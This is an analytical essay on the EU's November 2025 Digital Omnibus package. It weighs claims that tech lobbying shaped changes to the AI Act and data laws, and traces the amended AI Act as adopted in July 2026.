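On 19 November 2025, the day of the proposal, the Observatory announced that it had complained to the European Ombudsman about the digital package. It argued that the package "was developed in secret with business lobbyists", according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies but some warn of 'biggest attack on digital rights'* (2025).

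The fate of this complaint is unclear. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into reality checks on 2 July 2026, but in response to a complaint that a civil society organisation submitted on 29 April 2026, more than five months after the Observatory's announcement. The Ombudsman's case page does not name the organisation and lists the country as Denmark, while the Observatory is based in Brussels.

The inquiry nevertheless covers much of the same ground. In her letter to the Commission in *How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements*, Anjinho (2026) asked how officials distinguish a genuine request for expertise from a consultation on policy, and whether they have written criteria for this. She also asked how the Commission keeps business interests from dominating, and mentioned the complainant's allegation that the reality checks for the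 Digital Omnibus had one-sided outcomes. She requested a reply by 18 September 2026, including a list of all reality checks in 2025 and 2026 and the participants' affiliations where these were not already public. Her questions address the weak point in the Commission's argument, which is that the exception depends on what people actually discuss, though opening an inquiry is not a finding against the Commission.

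In a separate case, eight organisations complained in April 2025 that the Commission had prepared the earlier omnibus on sustainability laws without a public consultation or an impact assessment. The European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 23 June 2026, found maladministration, and the Commission began revising its rules on how it prepares laws. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a report for Transparency International EU, warn that the revision sets no requirements on transparency or balance for reality checks. If they are right, the Commission can prepare later packages in the same way without breaking its own rules. The Commission's 2021 guidelines, which they quote, told officials to consult "broadly and transparently" to avoid regulatory capture.

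The Commission rejects the charge of secrecy. In early 2026, a spokesperson told the Brussels Times for its article *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* that the Digital Omnibus came from a "comprehensive, transparent process" in which civil society, small businesses and academic institutions had an "equal opportunity to provide input". The Commission has also said that its departments announce reality checks on their websites and include the findings in the documents that accompany a proposal.

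This defence is partly right. Anyone could respond to the written consultation on the package, and the Observatory itself later used the companies' published responses as evidence. "Equal opportunity" is a fair description of that stage, but not of the invitation-only workshops. And the Commission can hardly call the whole process transparent while arguing that its transparency rules do not apply to some of the meetings. An announcement and a summary of findings show the public that a workshop took place and what officials took from it, but not who attended.

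### Meta's meetings with the far right

The Observatory also examined access to Parliament, which must approve the package. In a January 2026 analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that Meta had met far-right members 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous five-year term. They counted the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations groups as far right. In the week of 8 December 2025, Meta met four members from these groups, and most of the entries for these meetings mentioned the Digital Omnibus. A few days after the package came out, Google attended a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six members of France's Rassemblement National.

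The three groups were smaller before 2024 and now have about 180 members, a quarter of Parliament. Their growth explains very little of the rise in meetings, because even a doubling in size would only account for an increase from one meeting to two.

A change in disclosure rules could explain much more of the rise from one recorded meeting to 38. For most of the previous term, only committee chairs and members with a formal role on a law, such as its lead negotiators, had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The single meeting on record is therefore a minimum. Parliament extended the duty to all members in 2023, which the analysis does not mention. The analysis also doesn't give Meta's total number of meetings with members this term, so readers cannot tell whether the far right's 38 are out of proportion to its share of seats. It counts the ECR as far right, though the group regards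 itself as conservative, and it does not show how many of the 38 meetings were with ECR members.

Comparing companies within the current term avoids the problem with the old records, because they all face the same rules and the same Parliament. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* describes American companies' contact with the far right as generally low, with Meta as the exception. In December 2025 and January 2026, Meta met the Patriots more often than any other group, according to Vranken. This is better evidence of a deliberate choice by Meta than the jump from one to 38, though two months is a short period. The generally low contact by other American companies also counts against the claim that Big Tech as a whole is allied with the far right. CCIA Europe denied that its own meetings with far-right members had increased, and Meta did not respond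 to the Brussels Times.

Vranken argues that Meta is looking for the votes to pass the package. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, had already passed the sustainability omnibus with far-right support and could do the same with the digital one. A company that wanted the package to pass, or to go further, would have good reason to talk to members who might supply the majority, whatever it thought of their other politics. The meetings in December 2025 and January 2026 took place after the Commission had published its proposal, so they could only have influenced what Parliament did with the text.

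## What the Digital Omnibus proposed and how closely it matched lobby demands

The European Commission presented two proposals on 19 November 2025, one amending the AI Act and the other amending laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. In the first, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission justified delaying the high-risk duties by citing late standards and governments that had been slow to name regulators and the bodies that certify products.

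### How the delay would have worked

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it formally decided that companies had enough support to comply, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The duties would begin six months after that decision for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. If the decision came very late or not at all, the duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the draft article in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts.

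If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 that the support was ready, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and the maker of an AI-based medical device from 1 March 2028. Without a decision, the deadline would have been 2 December 2027 for the hiring software, 16 months later than the 2024 Act required, and 2 August 2028 for the device, 12 months later than required. A decision could only shorten these delays, and for the hiring software only if it came before 2 June 2027.

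The last date would have effects well beyond 2027 because systems already on the market are exempt. Under the Commission's text, a provider that has placed just one unit on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sold its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 could still be selling it to private employers in 2035, though few programs stay unchanged for that long.

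This mechanism gave the company experts on the standards committee less influence over the starting date than DigitalEurope's version would have, because guidelines alone could support a decision and the last possible dates limited the delay. The drawback was that in early 2027 a company would not have known whether it had six months left or ten. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) warned in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a European Parliament committee, that companies would find planning harder if they could not predict the decision.

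### Registration, sensitive data and the data laws

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider treat a system used in a high-risk area as not high-risk if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format before a person reads them. Under Article 49(2), the provider must still enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed to delete this duty, calling it a disproportionate burden.

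Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrote that the deletion would "remove any possibility of public oversight" of the provider's judgement. That is wrong if it means oversight by public authorities, because the provider would still have had to document its assessment before selling the system and give it to a national authority on request. But a journalist or a rejected job applicant has no right to request the assessment, and the public would have lost its only routine way of finding these systems. Oversight would also have become harder for the authorities, who would have needed to learn that a system existed before they could ask about it.

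Another change concerned the use of sensitive data to correct bias. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. The 2024 Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extended this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. It set six conditions, including that other data, even synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and that the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

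The Observatory and LobbyControl described this as gathering people's most sensitive data "to train AI systems". That is misleading, because Article 4a covers only the detection and correction of bias. They also quoted the paragraph on high-risk systems, for which the permission already existed, instead of the next one, which extends it. Their better objection was that research suggests statistical corrections for bias often don't work. If so, companies would be collecting sensitive data for little benefit.

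The proposal also dropped companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and instead required governments and the Commission to encourage companies to do so. It extended some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission estimated the total savings at €297 million to €433 million.

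According to Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, the most far-reaching part of the package was its changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Information would count as personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person, so the GDPR might cover a file held by one company but not the same file held by another. Companies could refuse or charge for a person's request for a copy of their own data if the person was abusing that right for purposes other than data protection. Companies could also train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interests", though people could opt out. They would have more freedom to let software alone make important decisions about people. Some of the rules on cookies would move into the GDPR, with more exceptions to consent. The proposal would also merge several data laws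 into one and create a single portal for reporting cyber incidents.

### The comparison with lobby papers

In *Article by article* (January 2026), the Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's wording for eight of these changes, five to data and privacy law and three to the AI Act, with extracts from lobby papers. The two groups found that large technology companies or their associations had asked for something similar in seven of the eight cases. They attributed the eighth change, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers, but expected large technology companies to benefit too.

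Some of the matches are much closer than others. DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to clarify that data with the names replaced by codes is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably re-identify anyone, and the proposal does almost exactly that. Google wanted to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed allowing refusal when the person is abusing the right, which the German government had lobbied for. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration database, while Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, asked for the exemption that the Commission then proposed.

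The method is biased towards finding influence. The two groups started from changes that the Commission had made and looked for companies that had wanted them. The autumn call for evidence alone drew 513 responses, so they could probably have found a supporter for almost any change. To measure influence, they would also have had to start from the companies' demands, count how many the Commission did not adopt, and check who else had asked for the same things.

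The demands for a delay can be checked this way, because they were specific.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives' letter | A two-year pause of the August 2026 high-risk duties and the general-purpose model duties | At most 16 months for those high-risk duties, and no pause for general-purpose models |
| CCIA Europe | A delay of the Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards were available | Six months after a decision for high-risk uses and 12 for products, with last dates |
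| DigitalEurope | High-risk requirements to apply at least 12 months after the relevant harmonised standards | The same six or 12 months, which guidelines could also trigger, with last dates |
| Meta | A pause in implementing and enforcing the Act, and time for reforms | A delay of the high-risk duties, with some reforms in the same proposal |

DigitalEurope came closest to getting what it wanted, since the Commission adopted its idea of linking the duties to the arrival of standards. The final deadline for high-risk uses, December 2027, also matches the date implied by DigitalEurope's formula. This could be a sign of influence, but adding a year to the standards committee's own estimate gives the same month.

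The Commission refused any pause for the general-purpose model duties, which fall directly on companies such as Google and Meta. The high-risk duties fall on anyone who sells hiring software, credit scoring or AI-based medical devices, including many European firms. A proposal written mainly for large American companies would probably have done more to ease the general-purpose model duties.

### Did lobbying cause the changes?

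Many other requests failed. CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a statement the association issued on the day of the proposal, called the package a welcome step but complained that it did too little. The Commission had not raised the computing threshold above which the Act treats a model as a "systemic risk", narrowed the reach of the Act's copyright provisions outside the EU, or changed the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. The Commission also did not adopt DigitalEurope's June requests to exempt existing general-purpose models and to delete the Commission's power to write common specifications.

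These failures are weaker evidence against influence than they seem, because lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get. It is more useful to compare what each side got. Companies got part of what they wanted on the high-risk duties, while their opponents got almost nothing. The Observatory and other organisations had opposed a delay in July 2025, but the Commission proposed one with a four-week call for evidence and without the impact assessment they had asked for.

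That still doesn't show that the lobbying caused the delay. The standards were late, which alone would have forced the Commission to act before August 2026. But it could have written common specifications instead of postponing the duties, so the late standards explain why it considered a delay better than why it chose one. Governments may help explain the choice, since Poland, Czechia and Denmark had all argued for some form of delay. European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback* reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for less strict digital rules the day before the proposal. Their speeches came too late to affect the text, but they show that the Commission could expect support from the two largest member states.

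European companies wanted the changes too. BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), a statement by the main European employers' federation, described the package as a response to "long-standing demands from European business owners" and denied that it was "yielding to external pressure". The statement is evidence against the claim that Washington and Silicon Valley dictated the package, but because BusinessEurope is itself a lobby group, it supports the broader claim that business lobbying shaped it.

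Among the AI Act changes, the best evidence for the Observatory's case is the proposal that providers no longer register systems they have judged not to be high-risk. Dot Europe had asked for exactly this exemption, and late standards cannot explain it. However, the Observatory and LobbyControl produced no draft or correspondence showing that officials took the idea from a lobby paper. The identical wording from Google and Microsoft in the two groups' study of the Code of Practice came closer to showing such influence.

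The most plausible explanation for the delay is that the late standards created a problem, and governments and companies on both sides of the Atlantic then pushed the Commission to solve it by postponing. Comparing the proposal with lobby demands can't show how much each of these contributed. It also can't support the claim that the delay would let companies release risky systems "without any safeguards", because the Act's bans, the GDPR and product safety law would all still apply.

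### The replies

A Commission official said at a briefing that "simplification is not deregulation," according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025). The Commission also insisted that its changes to the AI Act were minor, but Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* judged that these reassurances had little success. In the proposal, officials called the amendments "technical in nature" and gave this as a reason for not writing an impact assessment. They added that there were no policy options they could meaningfully compare.

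That argument is hard to accept, because the Commission could have compared its mechanism with fixed dates or common specifications, and compared deleting the registration duty with shortening the registration form. Lawmakers later chose fixed dates and a shorter form. The Commission's claim that it had left the definition of high-risk systems and the requirements on them largely intact is more convincing, although those requirements protect nobody until they apply.

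Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a web page that collects companies' answers to accusations from campaign groups, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft to the January analysis. DigitalEurope replied to the Centre and rejected the Observatory's claims, but the Centre links that reply to a later report on a different planned law.

In *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), CCIA Europe told lawmakers that December 2027 and August 2028 were appropriate dates, but it called the decision mechanism "complex and arbitrary" because an early decision could leave companies only six months to prepare. It wanted those last dates to be fixed.

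### What became law

Lawmakers agreed with CCIA Europe on fixed dates, but so did others with different interests. Ireland considered them essential for legal certainty, according to governments' comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026). Parliament included them in the position it adopted in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* attributes this to a wish for predictability. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, whether or not the standards are ready. This gave companies certainty but removed the chance that the duties would start protecting people earlier.

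The Observatory's side largely won on the registration duty. Lawmakers kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and deleted only two items from the form: the provider's summary of its reasons for considering the system not high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available. The public can still find out that such a system exists and which exemption the provider relies on, but not the provider's reasoning.

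Lawmakers also kept Article 4a but tightened it. Companies may use sensitive data to counter bias only where this is "strictly necessary", rather than "necessary" as the Commission had proposed. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. CCIA Europe had asked for a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six months for systems already on the market, and lawmakers cut that to four. They also refused to extend the relief for smaller firms to companies of every size.

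In other places, Parliament and the governments went beyond the Commission's text. They added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

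The July law contains none of the changes to the GDPR or the cookie rules, which are in the separate data proposal. At a hearing on that proposal on 26 January 2026, members of the European Parliament raised the possible influence of American technology companies, as IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reports. Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"* reported that almost all the political groups criticised the Commission's plans. The data proposal then fell behind the AI one. While negotiators were finishing the AI text, the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* noted that Parliament could still request an impact assessment of the data proposal. The think tank doubted that the package would help European businesses, because looser rules in markets dominated by foreign companies might strengthen those companies further.
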